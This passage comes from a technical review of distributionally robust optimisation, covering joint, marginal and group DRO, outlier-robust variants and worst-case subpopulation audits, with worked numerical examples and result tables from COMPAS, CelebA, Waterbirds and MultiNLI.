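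until it reaches 1. For errors below one half, both terms rise with e. The classifier with the lowest worst-case error is therefore the one with the lowest ordinary error, which ERM on the 0-1 loss would also choose. Hu and colleagues prove the same for other f-divergences, as long as the worst case is below 1.

Suppose classifier A errs on 5 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller, while classifier B errs on 12 per cent of both. With group shares of 0.8 and 0.2, their overall error rates are 10 and 12 per cent. At r = 0.25, their worst-case error rates are 25 and 28 per cent, so DRO chooses A. Yet if the smaller group's share doubles to 0.4, A errs on 15 per cent of cases and B still on 12. DRO misses this difference because the shifts it considers can put more weight on a classifier's errors in either group, so the worst case depends only on the overall error rate. A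 larger radius does not help. At r = 9, the radius needed to cover a group that makes up 10 per cent of the data, every classifier with an error rate of 10 per cent or more has a worst-case error rate of 100 per cent, so DRO cannot distinguish A from B.

The result is weaker for the surrogate losses normally used in training, which are smooth substitutes such as the logistic loss. The worst-case weight on each example depends only on that example's loss and rises with it, so each DRO solution is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. For example, the Kullback-Leibler weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where γ depends on the radius. If γ = 1 and ℓ is the logistic loss, the weighted gradients are those of the exponential loss. With unlimited data and a model class that contains every function, both losses lead to the best classifier for the source. In a restricted class they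 can give different classifiers, and the steeper loss may well do better on a minority, as it did on the typewritten digits. Hu and colleagues are right that a lower error rate is not guaranteed, but their theorems do not rule it out.

They propose restricting the shifts. The modeller divides the training data into categories, for instance by class or by the time and place of collection, and assumes mixture shift between them, so all examples in a category share one weight. With a chi-squared radius of 0.25 on the two groups above, the worst cases become 15 per cent for A and 12 per cent for B, so robust training chooses B. If no such categories are available, the modeller can instead restrict the shifts to the inputs.

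They compared the methods on eight datasets with linear models, measuring the worst-case error over shifts in class frequencies. Unrestricted DRO did worse than ERM on five datasets, better on two and the same on one. Restricted DRO did better than both on seven. On the letter-recognition data, the worst-case error was 36.6 per cent for ERM, 34.7 for unrestricted DRO and 22.5 for restricted DRO, while the ordinary error was 14.3 per cent for ERM and 19.3 for restricted DRO. The failure of unrestricted DRO is more informative than the success of restricted DRO, which was to be expected because the test used exactly the shifts that restricted DRO had trained against.

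### Mislabelled examples look like a minority

A method that emphasises high losses also emphasises mislabelled cases. Suppose 1 per cent of cases in the original two-group example are mislabelled and have a loss of 5. At a chi-squared radius of 0.25, these cases receive a weight of 5.6, and the weight on the smaller group falls from 2 to 1.3, because much of the reweighting that the radius allows goes to the mislabelled cases.

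Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found that DRO did worse than ERM on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, and that its accuracy jumped up and down during training. They then repeatedly trained a model by ERM and removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, until 1,000 of the 5,049 were gone. On the remaining data, DRO was stable and accurate. Flipping 20 per cent of the remaining labels barely affected ERM but made DRO unstable and inaccurate again.

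DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) discards the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. Suppose at most a fraction ε of the data is contaminated and the loss has a bounded second moment. Then the exact minimiser of DORO's CVaR objective has a CVaR on clean data within order √ε of the best possible. In general, no method can improve on that order. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments to classify as toxic or not.

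| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| Chi-squared | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

DORO improves on plain DRO in every column, though some differences are well within the noise. On CelebA, plain CVaR also lowered average accuracy from 95.0 to 82.8 per cent.

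Zhai and colleagues present the method as an answer to a question that Hashimoto and colleagues had left open, whether an algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. That claim seems too strong, because they chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, and found no satisfactory way to choose without the labels. Losses alone are also not enough to distinguish a rare group from a set of mistakes. The best ε on CelebA was 0.005, while the smallest group made up about 0.008 of the data, so trimming could in principle discard more than half of that group.

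*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filter to a Bayesian version of DRO. *Contextures* (2025), looking back on DORO and related work, questions whether the many DRO methods of the past decade generalise better under shift at all.

### Training on small batches

Large models train on small random batches, and the worst cases in a batch have lower losses on average than those in the whole dataset. In the original two-group example, the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.60. The highest loss in a random batch of five averages only 0.44, because a third of such batches contain nobody from the smaller group. With batches of 50, the ten highest losses average 0.54.

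*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) bounds this bias for CVaR and chi-squared sets. For convex losses, the number of gradient evaluations its algorithms need does not depend on the size of the training set or the number of parameters. In experiments on MNIST and ImageNet, the algorithms were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that use the full dataset at every step. Hashimoto and colleagues instead avoid the bias by fixing η in the dual, which leaves an ordinary average of (ℓ − η)₊² to minimise, and then searching over η.

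### Moving points instead of reweighting them

Wasserstein sets, unlike f-divergence sets, allow for inputs that the source never produces. Their dual replaces each training point z with the point z̃ that maximises the loss at z̃ minus λ times the transport cost from z to z̃. Birrell and Shen analyse sets that combine the two types, so that training both moves and reweights the points. Allowing for new inputs makes computation harder, and Duchi and Namkoong note that tractable versions of the Wasserstein problem exist only under restrictive conditions.

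### Choosing the radius

When the radius is fixed, the guarantee depends on both the divergence and the radius, and the source data do not determine either. Duchi and Namkoong regard this as the most important limitation of their approach. The choice of divergence matters less when the radius shrinks, because the variance expansion then makes all smooth divergences nearly equivalent.

If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, a principled starting point is to set the CVaR level to α or the chi-squared radius to 1/α − 1, but this can work poorly in practice. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues got the best worst-group accuracy with α around 0.25, about thirty times the true share of the smallest group. Duchi and Namkoong suggest two heuristics for choosing the settings. The first is to sort the examples by label value into five groups, hold out part of each, and pick the settings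 with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The second is to use a small extra sample from a population known to be harder than average. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, 100 extra examples of this kind were enough to find settings that also worked on a rarer and more extreme group, with little loss in average performance. The second heuristic is more convincing because it uses information that the source lacks.

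Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess loss of ERM and Wasserstein DRO on the actual target, whereas most earlier theory bounds the loss on the source or on the worst distribution in the uncertainty set. The ERM bound includes a constant L times the distance from source to target. In the DRO bound, L multiplies only the distance from the edge of the set to the target, but there is an added penalty that grows with the radius. If the target is at distance 1, a radius of 0.6 cuts the distance term from L to 0.4L. Increasing the radius beyond 1 only increases the penalty.

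Robust satisficing is an alternative to DRO that replaces the radius with an acceptable loss τ. It limits how far the expected loss can exceed τ to a multiple of the distance from the source, and chooses the model that makes this multiple smallest. Bounds comparing the two methods favour DRO when the modeller knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because the size directly sets the radius. Robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the modeller badly underestimates the size. Simulations showed the same pattern, as did a stock-planning problem with rising demand, where robust satisficing cost less if early orders were cheap and the planner had greatly underestimated the rise. This advantage narrowed as early orders became more expensive, and DRO became the cheaper method once the planner overestimated the rise.

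## How can a model be protected on unlabelled subpopulations that differ only in their inputs?

Joint DRO raises the weight of any example with a large loss, whether the model predicts badly for that kind of input or the label happened to be unusual for it. If subpopulations differ only in their inputs, P(Y|X) is the same in all of them, so none can consist of just the examples with unusual labels, and protecting against such a group is wasted effort. Duchi and colleagues exclude these groups from the uncertainty set by letting only the distribution of inputs shift, which they call marginal DRO (*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, *Operations Research*, 2023).

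### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Suppose the source contains a hidden group whose share of the population is at least α₀. The uncertainty set consists of every input distribution Q₀ that such a group could have:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\alpha_0}=\big\{Q_0:\;P_X=\alpha Q_0+(1-\alpha)Q_1\ \text{ for some }\alpha\ge\alpha_0\text{ and some distribution }Q_1\big\}$$

As with CVaR, the importance weight w(x) of such a group is at most 1/α₀, but here it may depend only on x. Conversely, any weights between 0 and 1/α₀ that average 1 describe a possible group of share α₀. This is because subtracting α₀Q₀ from the population distribution leaves no negative mass, and the remainder, once rescaled, is Q₁.

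This restriction makes it possible to average over the labels before looking for the worst case. Write μ(x) = E[ℓ | X = x] for the average loss at input x, the conditional risk. Then

$$\max_{Q_0\in\mathcal{P}_{\alpha_0}}\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q_0}[\mu(X)]=\max_{0\le w\le 1/\alpha_0,\;\mathbb{E}[w]=1}\mathbb{E}[w(X)\,\mu(X)]=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

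The worst-case risk is the CVaR of the conditional risk μ(X). Joint DRO uses the same formula with the loss ℓ in place of μ(X). Its value is never lower, because joint DRO allows every weighting that depends on x alone and many others.

Joint and marginal DRO can differ greatly when labels are noisy. Suppose 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random, and a classifier predicts the correct label every time. Its conditional risk is 0.1 at every input and therefore in every subpopulation, so marginal DRO gives a worst-case error rate of 10 per cent for any α₀. Joint DRO gives 50 per cent at α₀ = 0.2, because half of the worst fifth of cases are errors, and 100 per cent at α₀ = 0.1.

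Averaging first can also answer Hu and colleagues' objection to DRO for classification. In the earlier example, classifier A errs on 10 per cent of all cases and 30 per cent of the smaller group, while B errs on 12 per cent of both. Suppose the inputs reveal the group but nothing else about where the errors fall. With α₀ = 0.2, the marginal worst case is 30 per cent for A and 12 for B, so marginal DRO chooses B. The joint worst case is 50 per cent for A and 60 for B, so joint DRO chooses A. This advantage depends on label noise. If the input determines the label, a classifier's conditional risk is 0 or 1 at every input, so the two worst cases coincide and the objection applies again.

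A modeller who cares only about some of the inputs can narrow the set further. Duchi and colleagues give the example of image collections that come mostly from western Europe and the United States. To protect performance across locations, the modeller lets X be location alone and treats everything else about the image as part of Y.

### A noisy majority

Duchi and colleagues compare the methods on the original version of the V-shaped example, again fitting a line through the origin. The 85 per cent of points on the right arm have label noise with standard deviation 1, and the 15 per cent on the left arm have none.

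The line with slope 1 fits the right arm. Its mean loss is 0.80 on the right, all of it from noise, and 1 on the left. Joint DRO at α₀ = 0.15 evaluates the worst 15 per cent of cases, and about three quarters of these are noisy points on the right arm, where no line could do better on average. It estimates the worst-case loss as 1.89, but the true figure for the worst 15 per cent of inputs is 1.16.

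Duchi and colleagues describe slope 1 as the ERM solution and a slope near 0 as the fairest, but calculating directly from their model gives a smaller difference between the two. Noise makes the majority's average loss almost flat around its minimum, so even a small noiseless minority moves the ERM slope well away from 1.

| Method (α₀ = 0.15) | Slope | Loss on left arm | Loss on right arm | Loss on worst 15% of inputs |
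|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Joint DRO | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Marginal DRO | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The example supports the argument, since joint DRO does worse than ERM on the minority and marginal DRO does better. But the differences in worst-case loss are only a few per cent. The marginal solution also does not equalise the two arms, because the worst 15 per cent of inputs includes points from the far end of both.

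### Estimating a risk that nobody observes

The formula depends on μ(x), but a dataset normally contains only one label, and therefore one loss, for each input. Using that loss as the estimate of μ(x) turns marginal DRO back into joint DRO.

Sometimes several people can label each input. If m people annotate each of n inputs, the average of the m losses for an input estimates its conditional risk, and the CVaR of these averages across inputs estimates the worst-case subpopulation risk. For losses between 0 and M, Duchi and colleagues prove that the error for a fixed model is at most of order M/(α₀√min(m, n)). With 10,000 inputs and ten labels each, min(m, n) is 10, so adding inputs would not improve this bound. Duchi and colleagues regard repeated labels as a gold standard that is rarely available. Some outcomes, such as whether a released prisoner reoffends, can be observed only once.

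Their alternative starts from an identity that avoids μ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+\big]=\max_{h:\,\mathcal{X}\to[0,1]}\mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,(\ell-\eta)\big]$$

The best h is 1 where the conditional risk exceeds η and 0 elsewhere. In a finite sample with distinct inputs, however, an unrestricted h could select exactly the examples whose observed loss exceeds η, which would reduce the method to joint DRO. Duchi and colleagues therefore require h to be smooth, so that nearby inputs get similar weights. A mislabelled example then cannot receive a large weight unless its neighbours do too, and their losses will usually be ordinary. Smoothness also helps when labels have no noise, because it prevents the weights from isolating individual misclassified inputs.

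Restricting h to smooth functions can lower the maximum, so the maximum now bounds the loss only of subpopulations whose density relative to the population varies smoothly. The ideal h also jumps from 0 to 1, so no smooth function can match it.

To deal with both problems, they replace the mean of (μ − η)₊ with a p-norm, (E[(μ − η)₊^p])^(1/p), for some p between 1 and 2. The p-norm is never smaller than the mean, so the result is an upper bound on the worst case. The best weights are now proportional to (μ − η)₊^(p−1), which rises gradually from zero. If μ is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance, these weights are smooth as well, and the restricted class can contain them.

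The p-norm bound also protects groups smaller than the modeller specified. It allows any weights whose q-th power averages at most α₀^(−q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and these include the weights of every group with a share of at least α₀^p. At p = 2 and α₀ = 0.3, it protects groups as small as 9 per cent of the population. This extra protection makes the bound pessimistic. In the example with losses of 0.1 and 0.6 on groups of 80 and 20 per cent, the true worst-case loss at α₀ = 0.4 is 0.35, but the bound is 0.6.

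Duchi and colleagues chose the p-norm version after comparing it with one that used weights from a kernel class and one that used smooth weights without the p-norm. The kernel version deteriorated less as the number of inputs grew, but its loss was higher throughout. When they trained at α₀ = 0.15 and tested on the worst 5 per cent, only the p-norm version still gave reasonable models. This is plausibly because of its wider coverage, since 0.15² is about 0.02, which is below the 5 per cent tested.

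### Sharing losses between neighbours

The final training problem has a convex dual, which shows more directly what the method does. For p = 2, it minimises the following over θ, over η ≥ 0 and over an n-by-n table of non-negative numbers B_ij:

$$\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\left\{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i}\Big(\ell_i-\frac1n\sum_j(B_{ij}-B_{ji})-\eta\Big)_+^2}\;+\;\frac{L}{\epsilon n^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\,B_{ij}\right\}$$

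Each B_ij moves some of the loss from example i to example j, with a penalty proportional to the distance between their inputs. (The full objective also keeps the expression in braces from falling below ε, a small constant that the modeller chooses.) A high loss next to low ones adds little to the objective, because it can be spread over its neighbours with a small penalty. The penalty is larger for a whole region of high losses, because the nearest low losses are far away.

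Suppose, for instance, that two examples have losses of 1 and 0. Set η = 0, and let c be the distance between them multiplied by L/ε. If c = 0.2, the optimal plan moves 0.45 of the loss from the first example to the second, leaving 0.55 and 0.45, so both count almost as examples with average loss. If c = 1, the plan moves 0.21, leaving 0.79 and 0.21. Above c = √2, the penalty for moving any loss outweighs the benefit, so the losses stay at 1 and 0.

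The constant L/ε therefore places marginal DRO between ERM and joint DRO. When it is zero, losses can be moved between examples without penalty, so every example ends up with the overall mean loss and the objective reduces to ERM. When it is very large, no losses are moved, and the objective is that of joint DRO with the same p. The right constant cannot be read directly from the data, because it depends on how quickly the unobserved μ(x) changes. The distance between inputs must also be meaningful, because if two inputs are close by that measure but the model's typical loss differs sharply between them, sharing their losses will hide the higher loss.

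### What the theorems promise

Duchi and colleagues' main theorem assumes that losses lie between 0 and M, that the inputs and labels have bounded range, and that both the loss and the conditional risk are Lipschitz. With d > 1 input dimensions, the trained model then satisfies, with high probability,

$$\max_{Q_0\in\mathcal{P}_{\alpha_0}}\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q_0}[\mu(X)]\;\le\;R_p^*+O\big(n^{-\frac{p-1}{d+1}}\big)$$

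where R*_p is the lowest value of the p-norm bound that any model in the class achieves. The choice of p involves a trade-off. As p falls towards 1, R*_p approaches the best achievable worst-case loss, but the error term shrinks more slowly.

The rate is very slow in high dimensions. With p = 2 and ten inputs, halving the error term takes about 2,000 (2¹¹) times as much data, and with p = 1.5 it takes about four million times as much. The detailed version of the theorem is weaker still, because it adds an error of ε^(q−1)/α₀ that shrinks only if ε does, and the constant in front of the main error term grows as ε falls.

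Duchi and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. The estimated worst case can be too high or too low, but only underestimates are dangerous, and the estimate is unlikely to fall below the population value by more than an amount of order n^(−1/4), whatever the dimension. Halving that margin takes 16 times as much data. They conjecture that this asymmetry explains why the method worked in their experiments even with many inputs. The conjecture is reasonable, but training on an overestimate may still produce a poor model.

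### When groups also differ in ways nobody measured

All of this assumes that P(Y|X) is the same in every group, which is doubtful when unmeasured factors such as income differ between them. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to a hidden variable C by assuming that knowing C would change the conditional risk by at most δ:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]-\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X,C]\,\big|\le\delta$$

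Any group defined by X and C together has capped weights on X, so its loss is at most the marginal worst case plus δ. Because δ is a constant, adding it does not change which model has the lowest bound. Their estimator instead lets the weights be a smooth function of X plus a bounded residual that may depend on C. In the dual with p = 2, the penalty per unit of loss moved between examples i and j then rises from L‖x_i − x_j‖/ε to (L‖x_i − x_j‖ + 2δ)/ε. Two people with identical recorded inputs can no longer share their losses without penalty, because they may differ in C.

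With δ = 0 this is marginal DRO, and as δ grows it becomes joint DRO. The estimate is again a high-probability upper bound if δ is large enough. Since C is unobserved, the modeller must choose δ from outside knowledge. In a simulation with known confounding, the worst-case loss was lowest when the assumed δ roughly matched the real amount of confounding, and both ERM and joint DRO did worse.

### Simulations, word pairs and wine

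The main simulations use the noisy V with up to 49 irrelevant inputs added. Duchi and colleagues trained at α₀ = 0.3 and measured the loss on the worst 5 per cent of inputs. With one or ten inputs, marginal DRO was clearly better than ERM and joint DRO from about 500 examples. With 50 inputs, it was worse than joint DRO at 100 examples but better than both ERM and joint DRO above 1,000, far fewer than one would expect from the theorem. On test groups of various sizes, its loss was at most 1.2 times that of the best model for the two true groups.

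These results depend on unusually good tuning data. L/ε was tuned on 1,000 held-out inputs with 100 labels each, although the method is meant to avoid the need for such repeated labelling. Performance was not very sensitive to the choice, though, and marginal DRO beat joint DRO over several orders of magnitude of L/ε.

Human ratings of word similarity provide a real test with repeated labels. Thirteen people rated pairs of words from 0 to 10, and the model predicted the rating with a quadratic function of the difference between the two words' vectors. Training used 1,989 individual ratings and ignored which of them belonged to the same pair. All methods had a low average error. On the worst 5 per cent of pairs, ERM was close to random, joint DRO cut ERM's error by nearly half, and marginal DRO reduced it further. This large improvement over ERM was measured on only about a dozen pairs, because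 the evaluation used 246 averaged ratings, according to *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, an earlier draft of the paper by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong.

For the third test, they trained linear models to predict the quality of 1,500 red wines from their chemical properties, then applied the models to white wines. Marginal DRO had a lower loss than ERM and joint DRO on the white wines overall and on every worst-predicted fraction tested. This held for all values of L/ε from 0.1 to 300, so it cannot be due to lucky tuning. The theory does not explain the result, since white wines are not a hidden subpopulation of red ones. A model that predicts evenly well across red wines may rely less on relations specific to the typical red, but one pair of datasets cannot establish that.

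### Predicting reoffending

On the COMPAS data, Duchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers with α₀ = 0.4 and divided the test data by one yes-or-no attribute at a time, such as whether the person was young. For each attribute, they took the higher of the two groups' error rates and averaged it over 100 random train-test splits. The table gives this average for ERM in per cent, and the other methods' differences from ERM in percentage points.

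| Attribute | ERM | Joint DRO, p = 2 | Joint DRO, p = 1 | Marginal DRO, L = 0.01 | Marginal DRO, L = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +10.0 | +5.8 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +9.7 | +5.2 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +9.6 | +7.4 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +10.9 | +6.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +9.2 | +5.9 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
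| Misdemeanor | 37.6 | +9.0 | +5.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

Joint DRO raised the error for every attribute, by 1 to 11 points. This fits Zhai and colleagues' finding that DRO on COMPAS improved after they removed the examples with the highest losses. Marginal DRO lowered the error for six of the seven attributes, by about 1 to 3 points. The reported uncertainty is about one point either way, so the gains for race and sex are more convincing than the gain for "old".

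In the paper's table, the largest reduction in error is for "other race", and the error for "young" rises slightly, although the text says the largest reduction, 3 per cent, is on the split between young and old. The error for "young" was by far the highest under ERM, so the method failed to help the group that most needed it. The earlier draft makes the same claim, but its table includes more values of L. At L = 10, the error for "young" falls by 2.2 points, but the other attributes show almost no improvement. By L = 100, the errors rise by up to 10 points and are close to those of joint DRO, as the theory predicts.

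As L approaches zero, marginal DRO should turn into ERM and its gains should disappear. Yet all seven results are slightly better at L = 0.001 than at L = 0.01. The differences are within the noise, and L = 0.001 may still be far from the ERM limit in these units. But some of the gain may come from regularisation or from the way the optimiser reached its solution, rather than from robustness to shifts in the inputs.

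### Auditing a model instead of training one

Every model in these experiments was linear or quadratic, and the method would be hard to use on much larger problems. The table of transfers has n² entries, so 10,000 examples need 100 million extra variables. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, note that each gradient step requires solving a convex program of that size. They also note that the method does not extend to deep networks that can overfit the training data. If a network fits every training label, its training losses are all near zero, and sharing them between neighbours has almost no effect.

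They therefore use the same worst case to audit a finished model on held-out data. The auditor chooses attributes Z to protect, which may be a few demographic variables or a description of the input, and then

1. fits a regression that predicts the model's loss from Z,
2. uses it to find the fraction α of cases with the highest predicted loss, and
3. corrects the average predicted loss in that fraction for the regression's errors there.

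After the correction, the estimate is essentially the average observed loss among the cases that the regression ranks worst. Li and colleagues prove that, under some other conditions, the estimate still converges at the usual n^(−1/2) rate even if the regression's error shrinks only a little faster than n^(−1/3). To use all the data, they rotate which part fits the regression and which part measures the losses. A bad ranking makes the estimate too low, so a poor regression can make an audit falsely reassuring.

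The procedure can also run in reverse, finding the smallest α at which the worst-case loss stays within a chosen limit. In the example with losses of 0.1 and 0.6, if Z identifies the two groups and the limit is 0.35, the answer is α = 0.4. The model is then acceptable for every subpopulation of at least 40 per cent, but not for all smaller ones. Li and colleagues show why it helps to include several attributes in Z. In a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone. The goal of protecting patients aged 50 or over of every race suggests α = 0.05, because the smallest such group makes up 5 per cent of the data.

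Auditing helps in choosing between models, although it does not repair them. Li and colleagues used it this way for image classifiers based on CLIP, a large network for images and text. Auditing is also useful because a shift is often less harmful than the worst case. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, a 2026 paper on models for tabular data, shows that the effect of changing group proportions depends on whether higher-risk or lower-risk groups become more common. An audit identifies the groups that would make a shift harmful, and it does not require giving up average performance to guard against all of them.

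### Whether noise should count

*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) extends the idea of ignoring noise to data from several known environments, such as hospitals. It splits each prediction error into the part that the environment explains and the remainder, and applies CVaR only to the square of the first part, so noisy labels alone do not give an environment extra emphasis. The method protects against large shifts that are rare in the training data, but it does not bound the total loss in a given environment, where the noise may be higher than average.

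For other purposes, noise in the outcomes should count. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes the CVaR of the loss from the CVaR of the conditional risk, and deliberately uses the former. (It calls this the "marginal" CVaR because it pools inputs and outcomes, the opposite of the usage here.) An investor who could be ruined by one bad year has reason to care about unlucky outcomes as well as bad average ones. A lender who wants a model to serve every group of applicants equally well has more reason to average out that noise first.

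## How does robust training work when the groups are labelled?

If the training data record which group each example belongs to, the modeller can build the uncertainty set from those groups alone. Group DRO assumes mixture shift between m known groups with distributions P₁, …, P_m, and takes the worst case over all their mixtures:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g:\;q_g\ge 0,\;\sum_{g=1}^m q_g=1\Big\}$$

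A model's loss under such a mixture is Σq_g L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) is its average loss in group g. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is there. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group, and the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta)$$

The model with losses of 0.1 on the larger group and 0.6 on the smaller has an overall loss of 0.1 + 0.5q when the smaller group's share is q. This loss peaks at 0.6 when q = 1. The objective does not depend on the groups' shares in the source. Hu and colleagues' restricted DRO has the same structure but limits how far the shares can move. Without that limit, the modeller has no radius to choose and mainly has to decide how to define the groups. Training uses the group labels, but the trained model predicts from x alone.

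### The training algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues train the model and the group weights together. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also lists their algorithm. It starts from some θ and some weights q, and at each step it

1. picks a group g uniformly at random and draws one example (x, y) from it,
2. multiplies q_g by exp(η_q ℓ(θ; x, y)) and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and
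3. moves θ by −η_θ q_g ∇ℓ(θ; x, y), an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's new weight.

Two steps on the V-shaped example show the effect. We start from the ERM line, with slope 1, and give each arm a weight of 0.5. Both step sizes are 0.5, far larger than usual, to make the changes visible. If the first draw is the point (−0.8, 0.8) on the left arm, the line predicts −0.8 and the loss is 1.6. The left arm's weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.8 ≈ 1.11, and rescaling gives 0.69 for the left arm and 0.31 for the right. The gradient with respect to the slope is 0.8, so the slope falls by 0.5 × 0.69 × 0.8 ≈ 0.276, to 0.724.

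Suppose the second draw is (0.5, 0.5) on the right arm. The loss is 0.138, so the right arm's weight rises slightly, from 0.310 to 0.325. The gradient is −0.5, so the slope rises by 0.081, to 0.805. After one draw from each arm, the line is flatter than before the two draws because the arm with the higher loss had the larger weight. With many small steps, the average slope approaches 0, where both arms have a loss of 0.5.

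For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters approaches the best possible value at the rate 1/√T after T steps. The bound on the gap is roughly proportional to the number of groups. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Sagawa and colleagues change the group weights gradually, which adds less than 5 per cent to the running time of ordinary training. They found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest average loss at every step, was unstable in some settings.

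### Why regularisation decides the result

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets where a model can learn to rely on a spurious correlation, one that holds for most training examples but not in every group. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men, and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictions. Dividing each of the three labels by whether the second sentence contains a negation word gives six groups. The smallest, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation word, has 1,521 of 206,175 examples.

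They fine-tuned standard pretrained networks in up to three ways. In the first, they used ordinary settings and trained until the networks fitted almost every example. In the second, they added a strong ℓ₂ penalty, λ times the sum of the squared parameters, with λ at 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual value. In the third, they stopped early, after one pass through the images or three through the text. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

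| Dataset and training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, ordinary | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
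| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, ordinary | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Under ordinary settings, group DRO changed nothing on CelebA and very little on MultiNLI. A network with zero training loss has zero loss in every group, so it is already optimal for both the average and the worst-group objective, and any remaining gap between groups at test time is due to generalisation. The paper's text reports no improvement from group DRO in this regime, but its results include a 17-point gain on Waterbirds. Different networks can reach zero training loss, so the path training takes can still affect test performance.

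A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example, so the objective determines which errors remain. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7 per cent of its worst group's training images correctly, while group DRO managed 97.5 per cent. Regularisation also keeps training and test accuracy closer together, so most of that advantage carries over to new images. The penalty does harm without group DRO, lowering ERM's worst-group test accuracy from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent. On MultiNLI, the penalty did not work at any strength tested, and only early stopping helped.

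Small groups still generalise worse. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the correction adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and would add 0.03 for a group of 3,500. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 on CelebA.

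### Could fixed weights do the same?

The natural alternative is importance weighting towards a target in which every group is equally common. Sagawa and colleagues implemented this by sampling each group equally often, and tuned all three methods for worst-group accuracy on validation data. Each table cell gives average and worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
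|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, equal weights alone achieve almost nine tenths of the worst-group gain. MultiNLI is better evidence for group DRO, since equal weights did slightly worse than ERM there, apparently because they put too much emphasis on the rarest group and too little on the others.

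If the loss is convex and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded, convex set, swapping the minimum over θ and the maximum over q doesn't change the result. There are then fixed worst-case weights q* for which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss. Other models may minimise it too, so training with these weights may not find the group DRO solution. In the V-shaped example, the weights have to be equal, and every slope between −1 and 1 then has the same weighted loss of 0.5. Training could stop at slope 1, where the left arm has a loss of 1.

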